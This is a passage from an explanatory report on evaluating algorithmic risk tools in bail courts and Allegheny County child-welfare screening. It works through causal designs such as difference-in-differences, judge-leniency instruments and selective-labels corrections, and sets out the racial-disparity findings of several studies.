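At the upper threshold, the 6.2 points therefore contain the effect of the recommendation plus one fifth of the effect of the label. Albright could not measure the label's effect there but could limit it. Before the law, 80% of the label's effect and all of the convictions' effect added up to 6.5 points. Assuming that a felony conviction never makes a judge more lenient, the label's effect is at most 6.5 ÷ 0.80, or 8.1 points. That gives two extremes:

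largest effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.20 × 0 = 6.2 points

smallest effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.20 × 8.1 = 4.6 points

Relative to the base of 16%, the recommendation raised lenient bail by 30% to 40% for marginal cases, those close to the threshold.

This range reflects uncertainty about the label but not sampling error, which is large because both earlier jumps come from less than three months of cases. The 2.0-point difference at the lower threshold is not statistically significant, so the data are also consistent with judges having used the levels in every case. A simpler check, on defendants who face a misdemeanour charge and have no risk factors, is more reassuring. A "low risk" label gives judges no new information about these defendants, yet their rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 points, from 66%.

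Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation takes less of the blame if the defendant commits a crime. The results are consistent with this, but also with judges deferring to the legislature or wanting to avoid giving a reason for an override.

The size of the effect also depended on where the legislature put the threshold. About 90% of cases scored below the threshold of 14 points, although judges had previously granted lenient bail in only 32%. Albright calculates that a threshold of 4 points would have matched existing practice, so the law could have used the same model and recommended leniency for far fewer people. Albright measured bail decisions, not crime, so the study does not conflict with Stevenson's finding that pretrial crime increased.

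### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. State law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse. For other reports, which mostly allege neglect, a screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor reviews the recommendation.

Since August 2016, screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Its model uses county records about everyone in the household, such as past reports, jail stays and court cases, to predict whether a court will remove a child from the home within two years. Race is not an input. The software converts the prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and uses the highest score among the household's children. Under rules the Allegheny County Department of Human Services described in 2024, a score of 18 or more makes investigation the default if any child is under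 16, although a supervisor can override that default. Investigators never see the score.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) estimates how the tool changed the gap between Black and White children. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool under contract to the county and still work with the county on other projects.

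The main sample contains 79,725 neglect reports from January 2010 to September 2019, about half of which involved a Black child. Before the tool, the county investigated those reports 10.9 percentage points more often than reports involving only White children or White children and others who were not Black. The researchers compared the change in each group's rate:

change in the gap = (Black rate after − Black rate before) − (White rate after − White rate before)

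Unlike an ordinary difference-in-differences, this comparison of Black and White families has no untreated control group, because the tool scored both groups. The result is the difference between the tool's effects on the two groups. The gap in investigation rates can narrow because the county investigates fewer Black families or because it investigates more White ones, and the result does not show which happened.

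| Outcome and comparison | Gap before the tool | Change in the gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation, all neglect reports | 10.9 points | −3.3 (−4.8 to −1.9) |
| Investigation, reports with similar scores and details | 6.4 points | −3.1 (−4.6 to −1.6) |
| Removal within three months, neglect reports | 3.7 points | −1.9 (−2.5 to −1.3) |
| Removal within three months, compared with abuse reports | 3.5 points | −1.7 (−3.5 to 0.1) |

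The investigation gap fell most among reports with scores of 18 to 20, by 6.0 points out of 9.2, and that reduction lasted. Across all reports, the gap fell sharply in the year of the launch and then partly returned. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the rule that makes investigation the default for high scores. This explanation fits the evidence from Kentucky, where a recommendation changed decisions even though judges already had the risk levels, and from Travis County, where the effects faded under a policy that left judges free to ignore the scores. Three places with different laws are too few to establish a general pattern.

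### Adding a third difference

The comparison between Black and White families would mislead if something else narrowed the gap at the same time, such as anti-bias training for investigators. Rittenhouse and colleagues could check for this in removals because the county investigates every abuse report regardless of its score. The tool should therefore not affect what happens to families reported for abuse, but a general change in the agency should.

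A triple-differences design calculates the change in the racial gap for neglect reports and subtracts the change in the racial gap for abuse reports:

−1.8 − (−0.1) = −1.7 points

The gap in removals between Black and White families barely changed among abuse reports, which is evidence against a general shift in how the agency treated the two groups. But the extra comparison roughly doubles the standard error, and the result is significant only at the 10% level. The available abuse reports begin in 2015, which leaves little time before the launch to check whether the two gaps were moving together.

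Outside events may also have affected the two types of report differently. About 22% of neglect reports mention a caregiver's substance abuse, compared with 4% of abuse reports. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that the opioid crisis mainly affected White communities. If it led to more removals of White children after neglect reports, the racial gap would have narrowed even without the tool, and the comparison with abuse reports would not reveal this. The analysis adjusts for drug allegations, which reduces this concern but may not eliminate it.

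The estimate for removals is also surprisingly large. The tool can affect removals only by changing which families the county investigates, and about 9% of investigated neglect reports led to a removal within three months. At that rate, a 3.3-point change in the investigation gap would change the removal gap by about 0.3 points. The effect could be larger if the tool led screeners to investigate high-risk families instead of low-risk ones, and the researchers present evidence of such a shift. Still, the reduction in the investigation gap is much better supported than the exact size of the reduction in removals.

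### The county's own evaluations

The county had already commissioned two evaluations from Stanford University. The first, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), used interrupted time series, a method that projects the pre-launch trend forward and treats departures from it as the effect. It compared about 31,000 children in reports from January 2015 to July 2016 with about 34,000 in reports from December 2016 to May 2018.

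A decision to investigate counted as accurate if the county then took further action or received another report within 60 days. By that measure, accuracy rose after the tool's launch, but the gain then partly faded, and it faded faster for Black children than for White children. Decisions not to investigate may have become slightly less accurate. The share of reports that the county investigated had been falling before the launch and stopped falling afterward.

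The second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), covered an updated model in use from October 2019 to March 2021. Its baseline was again 2015 and 2016, before any version of the tool was in use. The investigation rate for neglect reports rose by about 2 percentage points. Among the families investigated, the rate of removal within 180 days fell by 2.7 points after neglect reports. It also fell by 1.5 points after abuse reports, where the tool played no part, so the tool might explain the 1.2-point difference. The evaluators warned that they could not fully separate the tool's effects from those of other policy changes or the COVID-19 pandemic, which began a few months into the later period. Racial gaps generally narrowed, but some widened.

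### Auditing the model without estimating its effect

In *The Devil is in the Details*, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit that applies statistics to human rights, applied the version of the model in use in 2021, with the county's current rules, to reports from 2010 to 2014. The model would have labelled 33% of Black households high risk, compared with 20% of other households.

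The audit traces part of the difference to design choices. Using the highest score in a household raises scores for every group, but more for Black households. The model also uses permanent markers, such as whether anyone in the household has ever been in the county jail. That marker applied to 65% of reports involving Black households and 40% of the rest. The auditors then retrained the model without any such "ever in" variables. Its ability to rank children who were later removed above those who were not fell only from 73.9% to 73.7%. Among reports that listed five or more people, the racial gap in high-risk labels fell from 17.4 to 15.6 points.

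These figures measure how changing the model affects its output. The auditors did not try to estimate how the tool changed investigations, and they say their figures do not settle whether the tool is fair. Rittenhouse and colleagues cannot say whether a model without those variables would have narrowed the gap further, because the county never used one.

### Disagreements about facts and about estimands

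Some disagreements about Allegheny are factual. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, the timing of the launch was unrelated to other changes in how the county handled reports, but the 2019 evaluation lists several changes that accompanied it. For example, the county had required a home visit before screeners could dismiss some reports about families with a child under 7, and it lowered that age to 4. If this affected Black and White families differently, it could explain part of the change in the gap between them. County records could show how many families it affected.

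The studies also differ over what would have happened without the tool. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that the launch did more to halt the decline in investigations for Black children than for other children. Taken alone, this finding suggests the gap might have narrowed faster without the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues, whose data begin five years earlier, saw no consistent trend in the gap before the launch. A trend estimated from 19 months of data is easy to misjudge, so the longer record deserves more weight.

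The county's 2024 summary of the research credits the second Stanford evaluation with a 100% reduction in the racial gap in removals, although the evaluators' overall conclusion was that racial differences had narrowed but not disappeared. The summary also cites a 73% reduction from a 2023 draft by Rittenhouse and colleagues, whose published figure is 48%. These are estimates of different effects, because the draft's figure covers only families that the county investigated and the published one covers all neglect reports.

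The best-known disagreement is over whether the tool increases or reduces racial disparity, and it comes largely from using different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues (2022), whose study both the ACLU and the county cite, made another comparison, between screeners' decisions and what would have happened if screeners had always followed the tool.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Screeners with the tool against screeners without it | The gap in investigations narrowed |
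| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, second evaluation | The county after the tool and other changes against the county before them | Most racial gaps narrowed and some widened |
| ACLU | Black households against other households, scored by the same model | The model labels Black households high risk more often |
| Cheng and colleagues | Screeners with the tool against the tool's recommendations alone | Screeners' overrides narrowed the gap |

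All four results can be true together. Suppose the county receives 1,000 reports about Black families and 1,000 about White families, and the tool labels 330 and 200 of them high risk, in line with the ACLU's percentages. Without the tool, screeners would investigate 80% of the high-risk Black families (264) and 65% of the high-risk White families (130). With investigation as the default, they investigate 90% of both groups (297 and 180). The racial gap in these investigations falls from 13.4 to 11.7 per 100 reports, even though the tool labels Black families high risk far more often.

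In this example, the county also investigates 33 more Black families and 50 more White families than before. Whether that is an improvement depends on how investigations affect families, which none of these studies measured directly. Rittenhouse and colleagues treat a removal after a dismissed report as a sign that the county missed serious maltreatment. The ACLU's auditors object that removal is itself an agency decision, which the tool's earlier recommendations can influence. Resolving that dispute would take evidence on children's safety that does not depend on the agency's decisions, such as hospital records of injuries, rather than more precise estimates of the racial gap.

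## Using the chance assignment of cases to decision makers

Before-and-after studies need comparable records from before the launch, and many courts have used risk scores for too long to have them. In those courts, an auditor can use the judges' duty rota instead. A defendant who arrives on a Tuesday night sees whichever judge is working, strict or lenient, and the auditor can use that chance assignment much as a trial uses a coin toss.

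The differences between judges can be large. Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie (2025), in *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics*, describe a 1932 study from New Jersey, where cases were assigned to judges by chance. The harshest judge imprisoned 57.7% of convicted defendants, and the most lenient imprisoned 33.6%. They count at least 136 studies that use such differences among judges and among officials who place children in foster care, award disability benefits or grant patents.

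### The judge as an instrument

Suppose a court assigns 2,000 defendants to two judges at random, 1,000 to each. The lenient judge releases 900 before trial and the strict judge releases 700. A year later, 460 of the lenient judge's defendants have a job, compared with 440 of the strict judge's. The assigned judge is the instrument, and the calculation is the same division as before:

effect of release on compliers = (0.46 − 0.44) ÷ (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.10

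Release raises the chance of having a job by 10 percentage points among the compliers, who are the defendants that only the lenient judge would release.

With many judges, the analyst uses each judge's leniency, which is the share of defendants that the judge releases:

effect on compliers = Cov(outcome, leniency) ÷ Cov(release, leniency)

The analyst has to estimate leniency from the same records, which can reintroduce confounding. If a judge has heard only ten cases, each defendant's own release makes up a tenth of that judge's measured leniency, and that release depends partly on the defendant's prospects. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025) give a rule of thumb in *Leniency Designs*: the remaining bias is roughly the bias of a direct comparison between released and detained defendants, divided by F, a statistic that measures how strongly the assigned judge predicts release. If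 F is 5, about a fifth of the original bias remains. They recommend an estimator that leaves out each defendant's own case when it compares the judge with others who could have heard it.

The judge assigned to a case affects whether the defendant goes to jail, but not whether the defendant has a risk score. The basic design therefore measures the effect of the final action, jailing, and not the effect of the score or the recommendation.

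### Four conditions and how to check them

The estimate has this causal meaning only under four conditions, and a risk score can affect each of them.

| Condition | Meaning in a court that uses a risk score | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment is as good as random | Every judge sees the same mix of defendants and scores | A clerk sends defendants with high scores to the most experienced judge |
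| Assignment affects treatment | Judges release different shares of similar defendants | All judges follow the tool's recommendation |
| Exclusion | The judge affects the outcome only by releasing or detaining the defendant | The judge also decides who gets a court-appointed lawyer |
| Monotonicity | A more lenient judge would release everyone whom a stricter judge would release | One judge relies on the score and another on the police report |

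Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic US city whose bail court is open around the clock. About 60 judges take turns, with a core group working during the day and others at night and on weekends. People arrested at night may differ from those arrested by day, so the analysis adjusts for the shift and the period in which each judge worked.

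Random assignment can be partly tested, because it implies that a judge's leniency should be unrelated to anything about the defendant that was settled before the hearing. Angelova and colleagues checked 21 characteristics, such as age, prior arrests and homelessness. Under random assignment, imbalances at least as large as the ones they found would arise 28% of the time. The figure was only 6% among defendants whom the tool recommended detaining, which is a little less reassuring, although the imbalances were small. These tests cannot detect differences that nobody recorded. If a court assigns a judge a whole shift of cases at once, the defendants in that shift are not assigned independently, so Chyn and colleagues advise clustering standard errors by shift.

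The judge's effect on treatment is easy to verify. In this city, defendants were about 9.5 percentage points more likely to be released if their judge's release rate for other defendants was 10 points higher. But a risk tool can weaken the instrument. If every judge followed its recommendations, their release rates would converge, leaving no differences to compare.

Exclusion is harder to check. If release had the same effect on everyone, every pair of judges would give the same estimate when exclusion holds, so large disagreements between pairs would be evidence against it. But the effect probably varies between people, which could produce the same disagreements. The auditor also has to know what else judges do, because in this city they can order drug treatment, supervision or no contact with a victim, and each of those could change a defendant's behaviour after release.

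Monotonicity cannot be observed directly because it concerns what several judges would do with the same defendant, and each defendant sees only one judge. But it has implications for how outcomes and release rates vary together across judges. *Judging Judge Fixed Effects* (Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie, 2023) uses those implications to test exclusion and monotonicity together. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) adds random assignment to the joint test. If a joint test fails, the auditor learns that at least one condition is violated but not which one.

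### How differences in skill break monotonicity

Monotonicity is plausible if judges agree on which defendants are most dangerous and differ only in how much risk they accept. It fails if some judges are better than others at recognising danger. Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants, and 20 in each group would reoffend before trial if released.

| | Skilled, stricter judge | Less skilled, more lenient judge |
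|---|---|---|
| Releases among the 80 who would not reoffend | 75 | 72 |
| Releases among the 20 who would reoffend | 5 | 18 |
| Total releases | 80 | 90 |

Under monotonicity, the lenient judge would release everyone whom the strict judge releases, including 75 people who would not reoffend. The lenient judge releases only 72 such people, so at least three harmless defendants go to jail because they drew the more lenient judge. The instrument formula then gives:

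(0.18 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.80) = 1.3

Release appears to raise the chance of an offence by 130 percentage points, which is impossible. The true average effect is 20 points, because 20 of the 100 would reoffend if released and none can while in jail. The error is easy to notice here, but smaller differences in skill would give a wrong answer that looked reasonable.

Frandsen and colleagues show that the estimate is still a proper weighted average of effects under weaker versions of the exclusion and monotonicity conditions, so some violations are tolerable. Under the weaker form of monotonicity, each defendant must be more likely to go free with lenient judges in general, even if particular pairs of judges break the pattern. With only two judges, as in the example, the weaker form is no easier to satisfy.

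### Judges and the algorithm at the same release rate

Angelova and colleagues studied differences in skill by asking whether judges who override a risk tool make better decisions than the tool would alone. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

The city's tool adds up points for facts such as age at first arrest and prior convictions to produce one score for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. Defendants in the highest band of the new-arrest score, about 16% of cases, are recommended for detention, and the rest for release. Judges see the recommendation in a report that also includes information the tool doesn't use, such as a description of the charges. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct,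 meaning they missed a court date or were arrested again before trial.

A judge may override the tool for two reasons. The judge may want to release fewer people, or may disagree about which people are dangerous. A simple comparison of misconduct rates confuses the two, because a cautious judge who releases only the safest defendants will tend to have a low misconduct rate without knowing anything the tool does not. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate:

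effect of judge j's overrides = misconduct rate among the people judge j releases − misconduct rate among the people the tool would release if it released the same share

Suppose a judge releases 75% of defendants, and 13.5% of those released commit misconduct. If the tool's cutoff were strict enough to release only 75%, its estimated misconduct rate would be 12.7%, so the judge does 0.8 points worse at the same release rate. The judge looks slightly better when compared with the tool's actual recommendations, which would release 84.5% of defendants with an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8%. A judge who wanted fewer releases but ranked defendants as the tool does would have released the same people as the stricter cutoff and matched its 12.7%. The 0.8-point difference must therefore come from a different ranking.

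### Extending a line to full release

Nobody can observe the tool's misconduct rate directly, because judges detained some of the people it would have released. This is the selective labels problem again. The chance assignment of judges offers a way around it, since every judge draws from the same pool of defendants. If one judge had released everyone below a given cutoff, that judge's misconduct rate would be the rate for the whole pool. When no judge did, Angelova and colleagues estimate it from the pattern across judges:

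1. Take all defendants with scores at or below a cutoff.
2. For each of the 62 judges, calculate the share of these defendants released and the misconduct rate among them, adjusting for shifts.
3. Fit a straight line through the 62 points, giving more weight to judges with more precise misconduct rates, and extend it to a release rate of 100%.
4. Repeat this for nine cutoffs, which correspond to release rates from 69% to 100%, and join the results to obtain the tool's misconduct rate at any release rate in that range.

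If judges who released 80% of a pool had a misconduct rate of 12%, and judges who released 90% had a rate of 13%, a straight line through those two points would reach 14% at full release. The method resembles extending a fitted line to a score threshold, except that each point represents a judge instead of a patient.

This approach requires only a stable average relationship between judges' release rates and misconduct rates, not monotonicity. Avoiding the monotonicity assumption matters here because judges with similar release rates had quite different misconduct rates, which is evidence that their skill differed.

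### The effect of the overrides

At the judges' existing release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher on average than it would have been under the tool alone (95% interval about 1.5 to 3.4). Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better, and that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. Following the tool at existing release rates would have prevented about 300 instances of misconduct a year.

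The abstract of the version that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) published in the *Review of Economic Studies* gives the same 90% and 10%. The 2.4-point average comes from the 2023 working paper and matches their December 2022 draft.

The 90% figure depends partly on a statistical model. Judges heard about 600 cases each on average, so some did better or worse than the tool by luck. Before correcting for luck, 76% of judges had a higher misconduct rate than the tool. The correction assumes that true differences between judges follow a bell curve, but a method without that assumption gave a similar figure, 92%. The differences were also fairly stable. If a judge's first half of cases predicted a result 1 point worse than the tool's, the judge did about 0.7 points worse than the tool in the second half.

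Further checks varied the line, the definition of misconduct and the defendants included.

| Analysis | Judges worse than the tool | Judges worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 90% | 69% |
| Curved line instead of a straight one | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shifts | 97% | 41% |
| Line extended only as far as the most lenient judge | 87% to 90% | not reported |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
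| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| New arrests for violent crime only | 94% | 92% |
| Misconduct weighted by its cost to society | 91% | 80% |
| Defendants with a felony charge | 78% | 14% |
| Defendants without a felony charge | 81% | 80% |

Most judges did worse than the tool in every version. The share who did worse than chance ranges from 14% to 92%, so the claim that most did is much less secure. A more sophisticated machine learning model trained on the same inputs would have beaten an estimated 95% of judges.

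To find out why some judges did better, Angelova and colleagues compared 19 stronger judges with the other 43. The stronger group is larger than 10% of judges because it includes everyone who had a reasonable chance of beating the tool. The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and gave similar weight to the facts it uses, so the difference probably lies in how they used other information. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The stronger judges' rate barely changed, although the data are too noisy to be sure that the groups differed. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

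### Judges with other aims

The study counts a decision as a mistake if it leads to more misconduct at the same release rate, which is unfair to a judge who was pursuing a different goal. For example, suppose one defendant has a 20% risk of misconduct and another has a 15% risk. If detained, the first would lose a job and a home, but the second would lose neither. A judge who releases the first and detains the second raises expected misconduct but may still do less harm overall. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) criticize risk scores on related grounds, because the scores predict what happens if a judge does not intervene but leave out what the intervention would change.

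Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in this city lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct, and that judges are explicitly told this. They also tested whether several other aims could explain the result. If judges cared mainly about violent crime, they should do well on that measure, but 94% did worse than the tool. Concern for racial fairness does not explain the result either, because the more accurate judges tended to have smaller racial disparities in release. Within every group they examined by race, age, education and charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool.

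These checks work well for aims tied to a recorded characteristic. They cannot rule out that a judge aims to release parents of young children, because the analysis does not identify those parents as a group. Angelova and colleagues accept that if judges did pursue forbidden aims, the results would still mean that they fell short of their legal duty, but not necessarily because they predicted badly.

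Judges seem to respond to more than risk. In later work, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct barely changed.

The study's measure of skill may also include the effects of supervision and treatment orders. The stronger judges were 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision and 9 percentage points more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment. If those orders prevent misconduct, part of the stronger judges' advantage comes from the orders rather than from choosing the right people to release.

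### Whether the line is in the right place

The extrapolation has a surprising implication. Judges released 83% of defendants, with a misconduct rate of 15.9%, but the line puts the rate at 14.7% if they had released everyone. For both figures to be right, the 17% whom they detained must have been unusually safe:

(14.7 − 0.83 × 15.9) ÷ 0.17 ≈ 9%

Yet 42% of the detained defendants had a recommendation to detain, compared with 10% of those released. The curved line's estimate of 13.5% is even less plausible, because it implies a misconduct rate of about 2% among the detained. Sampling error may explain much of this. The 95% interval around 14.7% reaches almost 16.7%, which would imply a rate of about 20% among the detained. Lenient judges may also order more supervision or treatment, which would reduce misconduct among their defendants and lower the line at the lenient end.

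Angelova and colleagues reply that many judges release nearly everyone below most cutoffs, so the line does not have to extend far. When they stopped it at the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst for the remaining defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the tool stayed between 87% and 90%.

Their descriptive figures also allow a rough check that needs no line. The tool would have released 84.5% of defendants, close to the judges' 83%. Judges released most of these low-score defendants too, and 14% of those released committed misconduct. For the tool's overall misconduct rate to be as high as the judges' 15.9%, the low-score defendants whom judges detained would need a rate of about 30%. That is about twice the rate among the low-score defendants whom judges released, and close to the 29% among released defendants whom the tool had recommended detaining. Judges would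 need considerable insight to pick out such a dangerous group. The conclusion that judges did worse than the tool on average is therefore fairly well supported, but the exact size of the gap and the comparison with random release are not.

### One tool in one city

Bail judges in this city generally decide from the written report before the hearing, which usually lasts less than five minutes. Prosecutors almost never attend, and defendants appear by video from the jail. The report includes some facts that the tool ignores, such as whether the defendant is homeless, but these judges have little chance to learn anything beyond it. Doctors who examine patients and caseworkers who visit families have far more opportunity to learn things that aren't in the file.

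Evidence from other fields is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation made worse hires, and a 2022 study which found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more. They do not claim that their own percentages apply elsewhere. They conclude that no single rule for human oversight suits every setting, because the value of oversight depends on who exercises it. They offer their method for other settings where assignment is close to random and the aim is clear and measurable.

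The comparison is between judges with the tool and the tool alone, so it does not show whether judges decide better with the tool than without it. An average over three years of normal operation also shows little about rare failures, such as a software error that miscalculates scores, when a human check may be most useful.

Requiring every judge to follow the tool would lower misconduct on average, but would lose the benefit of the 10% who do better than the tool. A court might instead let only its best judges override it, but the court can't identify those judges from these data because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise.

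## Measuring error and racial disparity when outcomes are missing

The override study had to estimate the misconduct rate of everyone the tool would have released. An audit of racial disparity also has to measure how often the tool is wrong about each group. Selective labels make this difficult because the evaluation data come from the same decisions that the new system is supposed to improve (D'Amour, 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*).

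A gap in recommendations is easy to measure, because every case has a recommendation. Error rates also require outcomes, and *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes computing them only on accepted people as the naive approach. Suppose a tool is equally accurate for two groups of defendants. Each group includes 600 people who would commit no misconduct if released, and the tool wrongly recommends detaining 150 of them, an error rate of 25%. In both groups, judges release 400 of the other 450. But they release 100 of the 150 mistakes in the first group and only 30 in the second:

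error rate among released defendants, first group = 100 ÷ (100 + 400) = 20%

error rate among released defendants, second group = 30 ÷ (30 + 400) = 7%

The tool looks far more accurate for the second group because judges jailed most of the people it was wrong about. The more closely judges follow a tool's harsh recommendations for one group, the fewer of its errors about that group appear in the records.

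### Borrowing a lenient judge's outcomes

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed an early remedy, called contraction, in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used it to compare an algorithm with bail judges. Contraction starts from the cases of the most lenient judge, who has the fewest missing outcomes.

Suppose two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 150 commit misconduct, and the strict judge releases 700, of whom 90 do. The auditor ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by the algorithm's score and removes the 200 with the highest risk. That leaves 700, as many as the strict judge released, and the court knows whether each of them committed misconduct. If 80 of the 200 removed defendants committed misconduct, 70 cases remain among the 700. At the same release rate, the algorithm therefore appears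 to result in 20 fewer cases than the strict judge's decisions.

However, the 70 cases result from combining the algorithm with the lenient judge, who had already detained 100 people. Suppose the algorithm alone would count 30 of those 100 among its 700 safest defendants and release them in place of 30 others. If all 30 would commit misconduct and the people they replace did not, the total rises from 70 to 100, which is worse than the strict judge's total. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) therefore describes the method's answer as a single point within the range the data allow.

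Contraction also cannot evaluate a release rate higher than the lenient judge's, depends on one judge's caseload, and does not help with defendants whom every judge detains. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga et al., 2018) suggests filling in outcomes where experts consistently make the same decision, assuming their agreement reflects expertise. If they agree because they share a prejudice, the filled-in outcomes will reflect that prejudice.

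Another option is to ask experts to guess the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. Nobody can observe some of these patients' chances of recovery because of how doctors treated them. The paper evaluates models against actual outcomes for patients whose outcome is certain, and against the experts' guesses for the rest. The guesses are useful, but a model that matches them may only be repeating the doctors' mistakes.

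### Comparing defendants with the same potential for misconduct

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, use the whole range of judges instead of only the most lenient. They define discrimination as the gap in recommended release between white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. A defendant has misconduct potential if they would miss court or be arrested again when released. The measure compares white and Black defendants who would commit misconduct, makes the same comparison among those who would not, and averages the two gaps:

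Δ = (gap among those who would) × (share who would) + (gap among those who would not) × (share who would not)

Each gap is the white rate of recommended release minus the Black rate, so a positive Δ means discrimination against Black defendants.

The court does not know who has misconduct potential, but the formula does not require it to know this about any individual. For each race, let μ be the share of defendants with misconduct potential, and let ρ be the share who have misconduct potential and whom the algorithm recommends releasing. Then:

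recommended release rate of those who would commit misconduct = ρ ÷ μ

recommended release rate of those who would not = (overall recommended release rate − ρ) ÷ (1 − μ)

The overall rate is on file, so the only missing quantities are μ and ρ for each race, four averages in all.

To estimate them, Arnold and colleagues used 595,186 New York City cases from November 2008 to November 2013. A rotating calendar assigned 268 judges to court shifts. For each judge and race, the researchers calculated the release rate, the share of released defendants who committed misconduct, and the share who committed misconduct after a recommendation to release. They then fitted a curve to each misconduct share and extended it to a release rate of 100%, the same kind of extrapolation as in the override study.

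| Share of defendants | White | Black | How it is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released (μ) | 0.346 | 0.436 | Extrapolated |
| Would commit misconduct, and algorithm recommends release (ρ) | 0.226 | 0.213 | Extrapolated |
| Algorithm recommends release | about 0.784 | about 0.680 | Recorded |

The last row follows from the algorithm's average release rate of 73%, its raw racial gap of 10.4 points and the sizes of the two groups. The table is enough to calculate the recommended release rates of defendants with misconduct potential:

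white: 0.226 ÷ 0.346 = 65%

Black: 0.213 ÷ 0.436 = 49%

Among defendants without misconduct potential, the rates are much closer:

white: (0.784 − 0.226) ÷ (1 − 0.346) = 85%

Black: (0.680 − 0.213) ÷ (1 − 0.436) = 83%

Before rounding, the two gaps are 16.5 and 2.5 points. About 39% of all defendants have misconduct potential, so Δ is 16.5 × 0.39 + 2.5 × 0.61, or about 8.0 points. The published figure, which differs because of rounding, is 7.9 points, or 76% of the raw gap of 10.4 points.

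### What the 7.9 points contain

Most of the disparity comes from defendants who would commit misconduct. The algorithm recommends releasing a much larger share of the white defendants in that group, while the racial gap among defendants who would not commit misconduct is not statistically significant. An auditor who cared only about people jailed needlessly might find no clear disparity.

The measure can also show discrimination when a score predicts equally well for both races. Suppose defendants with a past conviction have a 60% chance of misconduct and others a 20% chance, whatever their race, and the algorithm recommends releasing only those without a conviction. If 25% of white defendants and 50% of Black defendants have a past conviction, the algorithm recommends releasing 50% of the white defendants who would commit misconduct and 25% of the Black defendants who would. Arnold and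 colleagues deliberately count this as discrimination. Their measure includes disparities from both accurate and biased predictions, and from both race itself and inputs correlated with it.

A different measure could support the opposite conclusion, that the algorithm is slightly more lenient towards Black defendants. Dividing ρ by the overall recommended release rate gives the misconduct rate among the people the algorithm would release, which is about 29% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. Both measures use the same four averages, so better data would not settle which one a court should care about.

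Misconduct potential also partly measures policing, because it includes new arrests. If police arrest Black defendants more readily than white defendants for the same behaviour, some Black defendants will count as having misconduct potential while white defendants who behave the same way will not. Comparing defendants with equal "potential" then misses part of the unequal treatment.

The extrapolation seems fairly stable. In the working paper, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) report 7.9 points with a flexible curve, 8.0 with a quadratic one and 8.6 with a straight line. The standard error of the 7.9 estimate is 0.7, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 6.5 to 9.3. The misconduct rate rises with judges' release rates, as expected if judges tend to detain riskier people.

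Correcting for missing outcomes made little difference in New York. When the researchers calculated Δ only from released defendants, it was 1.2 points lower, a borderline statistically significant difference. They conclude that there is little scope for this bias in their setting. But New York judges released 73% of defendants, and the bias could be much larger for a lender that funds a third of its applicants.

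Arnold and colleagues also built the algorithms they tested. The main one is a machine learning model trained on released defendants, without race, ethnicity or gender as inputs. A simpler model, inspired by a widely used pretrial tool, had a gap of 6.7 points. No New York judge saw either model's recommendations, so the study measures disparity in hypothetical recommendations, not an effect on who went to jail. The raw gap in release was 7.2 points for the judges and 10.4 for the main algorithm, so following its every recommendation would have widened the gap. An auditor could apply the same method to a deployed tool if the court had stored the tool's recommendations and assigned judges at random.

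### Removing the disparity

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, use the same extrapolation to change the algorithm. They work with linear scores, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. In such a score, the racial gap at equal misconduct potential is also a sum:

gap in score = sum over inputs of (racial gap in the input at equal potential × the input's weight)

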